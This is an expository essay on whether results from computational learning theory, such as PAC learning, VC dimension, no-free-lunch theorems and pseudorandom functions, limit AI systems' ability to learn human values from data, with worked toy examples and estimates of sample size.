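# Whether the limits of learnability bear on learning human values from data

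## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what a machine can learn from examples, how many examples it needs and how long it must compute. Some of its theorems are encouraging, but others prove that certain patterns cannot be learned with any feasible amount of data or computing. These negative results matter to AI safety because developers mostly have AI systems learn human values from data instead of writing the values in by hand. The data include text that people wrote, people's choices between two answers, and verdicts on described acts. If human values were among the patterns that no machine can feasibly learn, this approach would fail however large the system grew. Otherwise, it may still fail, but these theorems would not be a reason to expect that.

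The success of neural networks has encouraged the view that such theorems hardly matter. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Deep learning trains networks of many layers by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of this view in *The Intelligence Age* (2024), an essay on his own website. He wrote that humanity had discovered an algorithm that "could really, truly learn any distribution of data", and added in parentheses that it could learn the underlying "rules" that produce any such distribution. A distribution describes how often each possible item occurs, such as each sentence people might write. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* quoted the passage but reported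 that people in the industry had focused on Altman's forecast of superintelligence within "a few thousand days". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) reported that a significant number of technical experts doubted that OpenAI's approach alone would solve the remaining problems.

Researchers have made similar claims. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* that accurate prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Because people's thoughts, feelings and ideas cause what they write, he said, all of these "could be deduced from next-token prediction". Values are presumably among the causes too. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, describes the ideas that training amounts to a search for simple programs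 that explain the data and that networks "can learn whatever structure is there". The essay presents these ideas as widespread at the leading laboratories but calls them a hypothesis.

Altman's sentence is false if taken literally. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are short rules whose output no fast test can distinguish from chance, and no feasible learner can recover those rules. He presumably meant the distributions found in the world, which neural networks have learned remarkably well. The question is then whether human values are a target that networks can also learn well. A target is the function a learner is trying to learn, such as the function from a described act to people's verdict on it.

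### Five questions in one

"Can a network learn this target?" runs together at least five questions:

1. Can a network of feasible size represent the target at all?
2. Would unlimited data single the target out, or would other functions fit just as well? This is the question of identifiability.
3. How many examples does a learner need, whatever its computing time? This number is the sample complexity.
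4. Once the examples suffice, how much computation does it take to find the target in them? Where no fast algorithm can do it, or nobody knows one, the target is computationally hard.
5. Does gradient descent, the algorithm that developers actually use, find it?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, uses a coarser division into approximation (which functions a network can represent), optimization (whether an algorithm can find a good one) and generalization (whether fitting the sample helps with new cases). The finer division is useful because the remedies differ. More data fixes a shortage of examples but doesn't help when the data cannot identify the target. A better training method may help with a target on which gradient descent fails, but no method helps with one that is hard for every fast algorithm.

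In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff defined an ideal learner that considers every program that could have produced the observations, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and drops those that the next observation contradicts. *Deep learning as program synthesis* explains that such a learner would eventually find any computable structure in its data. However, the pure form is incomputable, and even the approximations are exponentially slow. Proving that the data contain the answer therefore does not prove that a machine can extract it.

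### What a network can represent

People who defend the sweeping claim often begin with the universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved in different versions in the late 1980s. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of d-dimensional space, and any error ε greater than zero. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer of N units,

φ(x) = w₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + w_Nσ(a_N·x + b_N) + c,

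that stays within ε of f everywhere in the region. Here σ is a fixed bend in the curve, the same for every unit. Almost any bend will do so long as it is not a polynomial. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the reason in a few lines. With a large weight inside it, an S-shaped σ becomes nearly a step. The difference of two steps is a bump. Set enough bumps side by side, each at the right height, and they trace out whatever function one likes.

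This theorem establishes that good weights exist. Halverson points out that it leaves open how many units a given accuracy requires and how to find those weights. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) states that approximation theorems provide "no efficiency, training, nor generalization guarantees".

The universal approximation theorem does not say how many units a network needs, and this is a serious omission. *Deep learning as program synthesis* cites a 1989 bound by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli on any continuous scheme for approximating all smooth functions of d variables. To reach an error of ε, the number of parameters must grow at least like ε^(−d/r), where r measures the functions' smoothness. For an error of 0.1, a hundred variables and r = 1, that is on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ parameters. Doubling the smoothness reduces the number to 10⁵⁰, which is still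 impractical. For arbitrary functions, the bump construction amounts to a lookup table. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* notes that polynomials are universal approximators too. Weierstrass proved this in 1885, and nobody concluded that polynomials could learn any distribution of data.

Networks can avoid the explosion when the target has structure. If a circuit of modest size can compute a function by combining small steps, a network of modest size can represent it. People reach moral verdicts with a finite brain, often in seconds, so some such circuit should be able to compute their verdicts, though it may be large. The transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has a further restriction. A transformer of fixed depth performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token it produces, and Halverson notes that it cannot solve some inherently sequential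 problems unless it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back.

Even the determinedly sceptical *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) grants that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", but it denies that this shows the right function can be learned. The paper adds that the theorem covers a fixed function on a bounded domain, whereas living things and societies keep moving into new conditions. That objection is fair, but it concerns the data, which come from earlier conditions, and a bigger network would not resolve it.

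The gap between representing a function and learning it also matters for real networks. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* cites work by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz and by Telgarsky on fractal-like functions that deep networks can express compactly but do not learn in practice. Universal approximation therefore resolves only one of the five worries.

### What counts as having learned

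To ask how many examples or how much computing a target needs, one has to fix what success would be. The standard definition goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984 and carries the name PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". It starts from a hypothesis class H, the set of functions among which the target is assumed to lie. Inputs x arrive at random from some distribution D, and each example pairs an input with its correct label f(x). A learner PAC-learns H if, for every target f in H, every D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, some finite number of examples lets it output a function h for which

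the probability that h(x) differs from f(x), on a new x from D, is at most ε,

and if it manages this with probability at least 1 − δ. The accuracy parameter ε is the "approximately", the share of new cases that h may get wrong. The confidence parameter δ is the "probably": now and then the random sample will be so unrepresentative that no learner could do well with it. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 samples in 100 must lead to a function that errs on no more than one new case in twenty. Efficient PAC learning demands in addition that the computing time grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. A class can pass the test on examples and fail the test on time.

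Two parts of the definition matter a lot when the target is human values. One is the hypothesis class, because a guarantee of learning requires some restriction on the possible functions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the "no free lunch" theorem behind this: if any function could have produced the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other. A learner succeeds because its inductive bias, which is its preference among functions that fit the data equally well, happens to suit the world. So no learner is universal in the strict sense of doing well on every target from limited data.

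ε measures average error over D, the distribution that supplied the training examples, so the definition gives no guarantee about any single case or about inputs from another distribution. In its basic form, the definition also assumes that the labels are correct. People contradict each other and themselves, so the natural version for moral verdicts is a later one that allows for noise and requires the learner to come close to the best function in the class.

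### Matching the data and recovering what produced them

In his bracketed remark, Altman moves from learning a distribution to learning the rules behind it, which is a different achievement. A program has learned a distribution if it can predict or imitate the data, but to learn the rules it must recover the mechanism that produced the data. It can match the data perfectly without doing so, because different mechanisms can produce the same data. Suppose a man orders tea every day in a café where tea is also the cheapest drink. His orders are consistent with either a love of tea or thrift, and a program that predicts his next order flawlessly need not contain either motive.

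Planetary motion is a clean test because the mechanism is known. Kepler could predict orbits from geometry, as ellipses with the sun at one focus, and Newton explained them by a force. Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate many solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals and trained a transformer to predict the next ones. It predicted them accurately, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data. They then trained the model a little further, on a small dataset, to predict the force on the planet at each point. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need very few examples for that. It predicted the forces poorly, and when the researchers searched for a formula to fit its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different one for different slices of the data.

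*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to particular design choices rather than to the method as such. The original setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated. After 20 billion tokens of training, the model's map of space was still too blurred to work out distances and hence forces. Liu and colleagues fed in continuous coordinates and added noise to the training sequences to keep errors from accumulating. The network then fitted ellipses to the planet's whole past path, as Kepler would have. When they also limited its input to the immediate past, it formed internal representations of Newtonian force.

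So an ordinary architecture could learn the process, which supports Altman's side. But whether the network learned the geometry or the force depended on how much past data it could use, and orbits alone do not favour either. The researchers also knew which law they were looking for and could check the network against it, whereas nobody has a corresponding law for human values.

In one small case, a model learned a general method without that kind of steering. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes experiments in which a small transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock, from a fraction of the possible pairs. It first memorized the training pairs and did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, it abruptly began to get the rest right, and researchers who examined the weights found that it had built a trigonometric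 procedure for adding angles on a circle. The memorized table and the procedure fitted the training data equally well, but something in the training favoured the procedure. The essay guesses that this was a bias towards simplicity.

*The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023) makes an often-repeated claim about models matching in their outputs. Its author, an OpenAI employee, reported from long experience that nearly every model with enough weights and training time, given the same data, "converges to the same point", so the dataset alone determines behaviour. His evidence was that different kinds of image generator end up producing the same images, which is agreement in output on familiar material. Two orbit predictors can agree in the same way while one uses ellipses and the other uses forces, and their predictions differ only on new kinds of problems.

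Matching the training data is good enough for a system that will only meet cases like those in the data. But people want AI systems to respect human values in situations that nobody has yet described.

### What "human values" could mean as a target

The limits of learnability can't be applied to human values until someone specifies the function to be learned. The phrase "human values" covers several functions, and they differ in ordinary life. For example, a woman might tell a survey that she ought to visit her father more often, yet stay at home most weekends.

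If the target is her observed choices, the function maps her situation to what she does, and the right prediction is that she stays at home. Purchases, clicks and travel records provide abundant data of this sort, but the data reflect her tiredness and habits along with anything we would call a value. If the target is her stated judgments, the function maps a described act to her verdict, and the right answer is that she ought to go. This target fits the PAC definition best, since each example comes with its label. Surveys and much ordinary writing supply such examples directly.

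Many philosophers would say that what matters is instead the judgment she would reach after reflection, given the facts and time to think. She might decide that the visits do her father no good, or that she has been making excuses. Labels for this kind of judgment are scarce, because hardly anyone has gone through the reflection, and people disagree about which conditions count as good reflection.

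Or the target could be a reward function behind her behaviour, a score over outcomes that her actions tend to raise, allowing for mistakes. Nobody observes such a score, so researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer one from a record of behaviour. The pressing question is identifiability, as it was with the tea drinker.

Each version must also specify whether the values are one person's or some combination of many people's. Whether a system that learns one of these functions accurately will also act on it is a separate question.

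### How language models get such data

Language models meet human values first in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, much of it advice, complaint, argument and praise. A second stage, post-training, uses data that developers collect for the purpose. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, the model first learns to follow instructions from examples. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these picks developers train a reward model, usually a language model with its output replaced by a single number r, the score. The common way to connect scores with picks is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j as

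P(i over j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. The judge picks the higher-scoring answer about 73 times in 100 when it leads by one point, and about 88 times when it leads by two. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score well.

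Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, and treats the reward model as a proxy for the true objective. In terms of the targets above, the data are an unusual kind of observed choice, in which a judge compares two texts. The formula treats these choices as noisy signs of a hidden score, so anyone who uses it is already inferring something like a reward function from choices.

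### Two rules for a running example

A toy case helps keep the questions apart. In it, 100 yes-or-no features describe every act, such as whether it broke a promise, whether it caused pain, and whether the other person consented. The variables x₁ to x₁₀₀ record the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A learner sees the features of some acts along with people's verdicts on them, "wrong" or "acceptable", and has to predict the verdicts on new acts.

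Under rule A, each feature has a weight, and people judge an act wrong when w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ exceeds some threshold. Causing pain might weigh heavily towards "wrong" and consent heavily against. The learner does not know the weights, but a given feature always pushes in the same direction, whatever else is true of the act.

Under rule B, only six of the 100 features matter, and the learner does not know which six. An act is "wrong" when an odd number of the six are present and "acceptable" when the number is even. This kind of rule is called a parity. If causing pain is one of the six, adding pain to an acceptable act makes it wrong, and adding it to a wrong act makes it acceptable. If the features also occur independently, each in half of all acts, someone who knew about the other 99 features but not whether the act caused pain could predict the verdict no better than chance.

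Neither rule is a serious theory of ethics. Moral judgment partly resembles both, since consent can make a punch acceptable that would otherwise be assault, and a sum of fixed weights does not capture every such reversal. But a rule in which each of six features always reverses the verdict is far stranger than any rule people use to judge one another.

A small network can represent both rules, whereas an arbitrary rule over 100 yes-or-no features would need a table of 2¹⁰⁰ entries, about 10³⁰. Rule A needs one unit that adds up the weights and compares the sum with the threshold. Rule B needs six hidden units. The first switches on when at least one of the six relevant features is present, the second when at least two are, and so on up to six. The network then adds their outputs with alternating signs, starting with plus. With three features present the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, "wrong"; with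 four it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, "acceptable". Someone who knew the six features could quickly write down the weights, but the learner has only the examples.

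## How many examples a set of values would take to learn

The number of examples a learner needs depends mainly on how many rules it has to treat as possible. If it treats every function from acts to verdicts as possible, the no-free-lunch theorem applies and no practical number is enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a version of the theorem with definite numbers in *Understanding Machine Learning*. For any learning algorithm, and any number of examples smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a target on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error of 1/8 or more, although some other algorithm would learn that target perfectly. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives the proof in a form that a computer can check.

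If a learner sees m examples drawn from 2m equally likely acts, at least half of the acts remain unseen. For every assignment of verdicts in which a particular unseen act is unacceptable, there is another in which it is acceptable and everything the learner saw is the same. Averaged over all assignments, the learner is therefore wrong about half of the unseen acts, which is at least a quarter of all the acts. It must do at least that badly on some assignment. With 100 yes-or-no features there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible acts, so any learner with fewer than 2⁹⁹ examples fails on some set of verdicts.

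The theorem applies to recognizing cats as much as to judging acts, yet machines recognize cats very well. Nearly all the functions the theorem averages over are patternless tables of verdicts that no one holds. A restricted hypothesis class can leave those out, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David divide the error of a learner that uses such a class into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best function in the class, and no amount of data reduces it. The estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse function in the class, and more data reduces it. Widening the class tends to lower the approximation error and raise the estimation error. If the class left out real human values, more data could not correct the resulting error.

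### Counting the candidates

For a finite class, a few lines of algebra give a sufficient number of examples. Suppose that the true rule is in the class H and that the learner outputs any rule that fits all m examples. A bad rule, meaning one whose error exceeds ε, fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε. It fits all m with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

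m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For rule B, the parity of six unknown features, there are about 1.19 billion ways to choose the six out of 100, and the natural logarithm of that number is 20.9. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives (20.9 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 510 examples. So 510 judged acts are enough to eliminate, with 99% confidence, every candidate that errs on more than 5% of acts. Fewer are needed if the features occur independently, each in half of all acts. A wrong set of six then disagrees with the right one on half of the acts, so 37 examples are enough to eliminate all the wrong sets with the same confidence. Finding the one set that remains can still be hard, especially for gradient descent.

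The number of examples needed depends only on the logarithm of |H|, so a much larger class requires relatively few more. A learner that did not know how many features matter would have 2¹⁰⁰ candidates to choose from, about 10²¹ times as many as before, but it would need only about 1,480 examples instead of 510.

Real verdicts are noisier than this, so the learner can only aim to come within ε of the best rule in the class. The textbook's bound for that case is 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², which is about 21,000 examples for rule B, some forty times as many as before. Because the bound is divided by ε², halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of examples.

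### Infinite classes

The weights and the threshold in rule A can be any real numbers, so its class is infinite and the finite-class formula, which uses ln|H|, gives no usable figure. If a computer stores each number in, say, 64 bits, the class becomes finite. The 100 weights and the threshold then take 6,464 bits, and the formula gives about 90,000 examples. But this figure depends on how the computer stores numbers.

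The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension avoids that dependence. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Suppose an act is wrong if it causes more than a certain amount of pain, and only that threshold has to be learned. Any single act can be labelled wrong or acceptable by choosing a suitable threshold, but no threshold labels the less painful of two acts wrong and the more painful one acceptable. This class therefore has VC dimension 1, although it contains infinitely many thresholds.

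A class of yes-or-no functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, a result Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. With clean labels, the number of examples needed is between a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε and another constant times (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. If d is infinite, then for any number of examples, the class shatters some set twice as large. By the no-free-lunch argument, every learner given that many examples then does poorly on some function in the class.

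Rule A's class has VC dimension 101, and rule B's has at most 30, so by this measure the strange rule needs fewer examples to learn than the ordinary one. Sample complexity reflects how many possibilities the learner has to tell apart, and a class of strange rules can be small. The number of adjustable parameters is not a reliable guide to sample complexity either. The textbook describes a class of sine waves that has only one parameter, the frequency, but infinite VC dimension.

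### Learning preferences from purchases

Economists have studied the same question for preferences, with purchases as the data. The theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, assumes that a shopper buys the bundle of goods she values most among those she can afford. An observer uses her purchases to infer a utility function, which assigns each bundle a score. *Recovering utility* (2023) points out that this amounts to learning a classifier, since a preference sorts pairs of options by which one is better.

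Sydney Afriat proved that if any utility function that rises with the amount of each good explains a finite record of purchases, then so does one of a simple shape, and his proof shows how to construct it. But predicting new purchases is harder than explaining old ones, as Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) stress in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*. They report a 2006 result by Beigman and Vohra that if the learner assumes only that more is better, the class of functions it must consider has infinite fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values. Then no algorithm, however slow, can guarantee useful predictions from a finite number of purchases under every distribution of prices and budgets. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (2014) adds that the number of examples needed is still infinite if the learner also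 assumes concavity, roughly that each further unit of a good is worth less than the one before.

Under stronger assumptions, a finite number of purchases is enough. Beigman and Vohra themselves found one such assumption, a condition limiting jumps. Zadimoghaddam and Roth assumed that each unit of a good has a fixed value. If the shopper buys a larger share of the available tea than of the available coffee when tea costs twice as much, then tea must be worth at least twice as much to her. Their algorithm collects such bounds for every pair of goods and uses them to predict new purchases. It needs on the order of n² ln(n²/δ)/δ observations for n goods, where δ is both the tolerated error and the chance of failure. Ignoring constants, that is about 15,000 purchases for ten goods and δ = 0.05.

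Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022) do not assume that the shopper is rational in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*. They assume that purchases change only a little when prices or income change a little, and that the analyst knows a limit on how fast purchases can change. Any smooth function that fits enough randomly sampled purchases must then be close to the shopper's true behaviour on average. They describe these as mainly existence results because the limit may be hard to determine in practice.

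Even well-known theories of choice differ in how many examples they would take to learn. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, treat the VC dimension as the largest sample size at which no data could falsify a theory. They found that expected utility, which assumes people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, is easy to falsify. Max-min expected utility assumes a more cautious person, who considers several sets of probabilities and rates each option by the worst of them. Its VC dimension is infinite when there are three or more states of the world. By contrast, *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) shows that the usual models of discounting over T periods have a VC dimension of at most T + 1.

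A negative result of this kind therefore depends on the learner's assumptions as much as on the people it learns about. An observer who assumes only that a shopper prefers more to less may have no guarantee of predicting her purchases, but with a stronger assumption that is true of her, the observer may be able to predict them after seeing a few thousand. Researchers who want to prove human values unlearnable would have to show that no small class contains them.

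### Learning to pick an acceptable answer

Hanneke, Wang and Xu study this question directly for alignment, meaning training AI systems to behave as people intend, in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (August 2026). In their setup, a reward function gives an answer y to a prompt x the value 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not, and the true reward function belongs to a known class R. An existing language model, the reference model, answers each prompt acceptably with probability at least p. It produces k answers to each of m training prompts, and the learner sees which are acceptable. The reference model then produces k answers to a new prompt, and the learner has to pick an acceptable one.

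Their measure of R is its alignment dimension, the size of the largest set of triples that R shatters. Each triple consists of a prompt and two answers to it. R shatters a set of triples if, whichever answer is picked from each triple, some reward function in R accepts all the picked answers and rejects all the others. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can reach any desired accuracy from a finite number of examples exactly when this dimension is finite.

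The proof that a finite dimension is enough provides a method. The learner first trains a comparator to recognize the acceptable answer in a pair where only one is acceptable. For a new prompt, it compares every pair among k candidate answers and picks one with the most wins. If the comparator gets every such pair right and b candidates are unacceptable, each acceptable answer wins at least b times and each unacceptable one at most b − 1 times, so the learner picks an acceptable answer if there is one. Taking k = (1/p) ln(2/ε) makes it likely that there is. If p = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, eight candidates are enough. The learner needs roughly k²(d + ln(1/δ))/ε training prompts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

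Picking an acceptable answer can be far easier than learning everything people accept. In one of the paper's examples, the first of two answers to each prompt is acceptable under every reward function in the class, but the functions differ on the second without any pattern. The VC dimension is infinite, so nobody could learn the full list of acceptable answers. Yet the alignment dimension is zero, because the learner can choose the first answer whenever it is available. Similarly, if honesty were always acceptable, a system could always be honest and would not have to learn which lies people would forgive.

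The paper also shows that learning a yes-or-no reward function first and then choosing an answer it approves can fail where another method works. For example, answers might be ranked from mild to harsh, with a cutoff for each prompt beyond which people object. If the cutoffs follow no pattern, a learner can't use old prompts to predict the cutoff for a new one, but it can still choose the mildest candidate, which is acceptable if any candidate is. This result may not apply to today's reward models, which give numerical scores that could encode the ranking. Hanneke and colleagues leave that case open.

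The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including that every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable, that the labels contain no mistakes, and that the true reward function is in the class. Developers usually have people compare two answers, and the paper leaves the theory of such graded preferences for later work. The assumption about the reference model may be the hardest to satisfy in the cases that matter most for safety. A model that handles everyday requests well may never produce an acceptable answer to some unusual prompt, and picking the best of eight answers does not help if all eight are bad. Above all, we cannot use the theorem to determine whether human values have a finite alignment dimension until somebody specifies R.

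### How large the class of human values might be

Nobody can list the value systems that human beings could hold, but the length of a description puts a limit on their number. There are 2^B strings of B bits, so at most 2^B functions have a description of that length. The natural logarithm of 2^B is about 0.69B, and the finite-class bound becomes

m ≈ 0.69B / ε,

plus a small term for confidence. A million bits is roughly the text of a short book. At ε = 0.01, a target with a description of that length needs about 70 million examples. A brain is finite, so whatever function produces a person's verdicts should have some finite description too. The infinite dimensions that trouble economists need not arise, although a finite number can still be too large.

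The learner does not have to know B in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a bound for a learner that considers descriptions of every length but favours short ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every function h on new cases exceeds its error on the m examples by no more than

√((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m),

where |h| is the length of its description in bits. This version allows for noisy labels, and the price is high. To keep the gap below 0.01 for a million-bit function, one needs about 5 billion examples.

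The length of a description depends on the language used, and the choice of language is arbitrary, according to the textbook. A function that takes three bits to describe in one language may take 100,000 in another. The bound holds for any language chosen before seeing the examples, so a developer can pretrain a model on ordinary text, let that text determine the language, and then collect new verdicts. Human values may have a much shorter description in a language that already has short names for promises, pain and consent than in one that has to define them from scratch. The opening comment on *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point, suggesting that the more relevant quantity is how much information it takes to specify human values to someone who already has a snapshot of the internet.

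The Kolmogorov complexity in the essay's title is the length of the shortest program that produces something. The essay proposes the genome as an upper bound on the complexity of human values. Given human DNA, the DNA of enough crops to feed people, and some basic facts about chemistry and climate, a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate people, then whole societies, and study what they value. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, or 6 billion bits, which gives about 400 billion examples at ε = 0.01, or about fifty verdicts from every person alive.

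The essay also makes cruder estimates by counting the books one might need. Its low estimate is about 10⁸ bytes, because people learn to look after zoo animals from perhaps twenty thick volumes, and raising children takes a similar amount of learned information. Its high estimate is about 10¹² bytes, for a hundred good illustrated textbooks on each of a hundred subjects. The author says either amount would fit on a USB stick.

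| Length of description | Bits | Examples, clean labels | Examples, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short book | 1 million | 70 million | 5 billion |
| Low estimate, 10⁸ bytes | 800 million | 55 billion | 4 trillion |
| Human genome | 6 billion | 400 billion | 30 trillion |
| High estimate, 10¹² bytes | 8 trillion | 550 trillion | 40,000 trillion |

All these figures assume ε = 0.01 and give numbers of examples that are sufficient. The number needed may be much smaller, as it was for rule B, because a class can have a VC dimension far below the logarithm of its size. It may also be larger if the labels carry little information. Proving that values need too many examples would require a lower bound, for instance on the communication that many separate objectives require. Language models already train on trillions of tokens, so the figures in the middle rows are not absurd, but a token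 of ordinary text is seldom a judgment about an act.

### What the genome leaves out

The genome estimate is weakest on culture. Identical twins who grew up in different societies could disagree about arranged marriage or eating pork, and a learner could not work out from their DNA which twin held which view. The essay acknowledges that its bound leaves out "contingencies like history and social context". Simulating societies would produce possible cultures, but identifying the ones that exist would take more information. Much of that information is in books and on the internet, so a language model already has it. Less is recorded about people who write little, and hardly any about the private experiences that shape one person's values.

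The genome bound also leaves out computing time. It concerns only the number of examples, not how to find the right genome among 2^(6 billion) candidates. To test one candidate against people's verdicts, a learner would have to grow a simulated person. The essay assumes, for the sake of argument, a quantum computer that could simulate every atom in a human body. A description that a machine could use quickly might be much longer, because it would have to include what a brain normally works out over years of growth and learning.

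That longer description can be roughly bounded too. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, another forum post, notes that some language models with 8 billion weights fit in 8 gigabytes and contain a decent approximation of what people mean by goodness, along with everything else they have learned. If so, there is a 64-billion-bit description that includes a good deal of culture and runs fast. With clean labels, the formula gives 4.4 trillion examples for the class of all such networks. The formula treats every setting of the weights as equally plausible, so this figure doesn't forecast how much data a developer would need. It does suggest that allowing for culture and speed need not make the number astronomical. How well these models approximate what people mean by goodness is an empirical question.

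### Whether values must pass through a few dimensions

The same post argues that people's values are learnable only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a small number of channels. Its main evidence is a bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning from an expert's behaviour. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features and that rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. Then it suffices to observe

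m ≥ 2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2k/δ)

runs of expert behaviour. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a horizon of about 100 steps (γ = 0.99), ten features require about 120 million runs and a thousand features about 21 billion. The post concludes that if learning complex values took at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed".

That does not follow, because the post calls these numbers necessary while its own footnote says only that the number given by the formula "suffices". A learner with fewer runs may still succeed. The formula is also more sensitive to the horizon than to the number of features, k. The number of runs grows only slightly faster than k, so a hundred times as many features raises it about 180 times, while shortening the horizon from 100 steps to ten divides it by 100. For a thousand features over ten steps, the formula gives about 210 million runs, less than twice the number for ten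 features over 100 steps.

The post also cites a study in which four components, or directions, of a model's internal activity reproduced nearly the whole effect of its preference training. But a commenter objects that needing only a few such directions doesn't mean the values have a short description. A language model may well have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction works only because the rest of the network already contains what the model knows about elephants. The same commenter doubts that simple reward signals in the brain would imply simple values, because a mind also learns from its own long history. The evidence fits the more modest claim that once a model has learned the relevant concepts, adjusting how it weighs them may take few examples.

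Differences between individuals illustrate that claim well. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) represent each person's reward function as a weighted sum of features that everyone shares. They learn the features from many people's choices and then hold them fixed, so they only have to learn the weights for a new person, and a few comparisons can be enough. The alternative is to fit one reward function to everybody, but if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, always giving the majority's choice leaves 49% dissatisfied.

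The shared features still have to be learned from data, and the number of people matters as well as the number of examples. Barreto and colleagues prove a PAC bound in which some error remains if the number of raters is fixed, however many comparisons each makes, because people outside the group may want different things. For a fixed total of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a separately sampled person. A thousand people who each answer one question are therefore a better basis for predicting everyone else than ten people who each answer a hundred.

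## Targets that no efficient learner can learn

The figures above are numbers of examples and don't include computing time. A learner also has to find the function that fits the examples, which can take infeasibly long even when the function is easy to compute and a few hundred examples are enough to determine it.

In 1950, Alan Turing described a small program on a Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. *Pseudorandom Functions*, by Bogdanov and Rosen, quotes his claim that he "would defy anyone to learn from these replies" enough to predict the answer to a new number. Cryptographers have since defined this kind of unpredictability formally and proved, under one assumption, that functions with this property exist.

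### A rule with a secret key

The toy case can also include a rule C, which depends on a secret key shared by everyone in a society, a string of 128 random bits. To judge an act, people feed its 100 yes-or-no features and the key into a short program, which outputs "wrong" or "acceptable". The learner knows the program but not the key.

Such a program is a pseudorandom function if it runs fast for anyone who has the key, but no fast test without the key can distinguish its verdicts from a table of coin flips. "Fast" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key. The tester may choose each act to ask about based on the earlier answers.

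Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to build these functions from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast test can distinguish from a random one. The generator used here doubles the length of its input. The function applies it to the key and splits the 256-bit result in half. It keeps the left half if the act lacks the first feature and the right half if the act has it. It then applies the generator to that half, uses the second feature to choose again, and continues through all 100 features. The first bit of the final string is the verdict.

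This amounts to walking down a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ leaves and computing only the path taken. Anyone who could tell the leaves from random bits could also tell the generator's output from random bits at some level of the tree. The generator needs only a one-way function, which is fast to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate. Bogdanov and Rosen state that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do.

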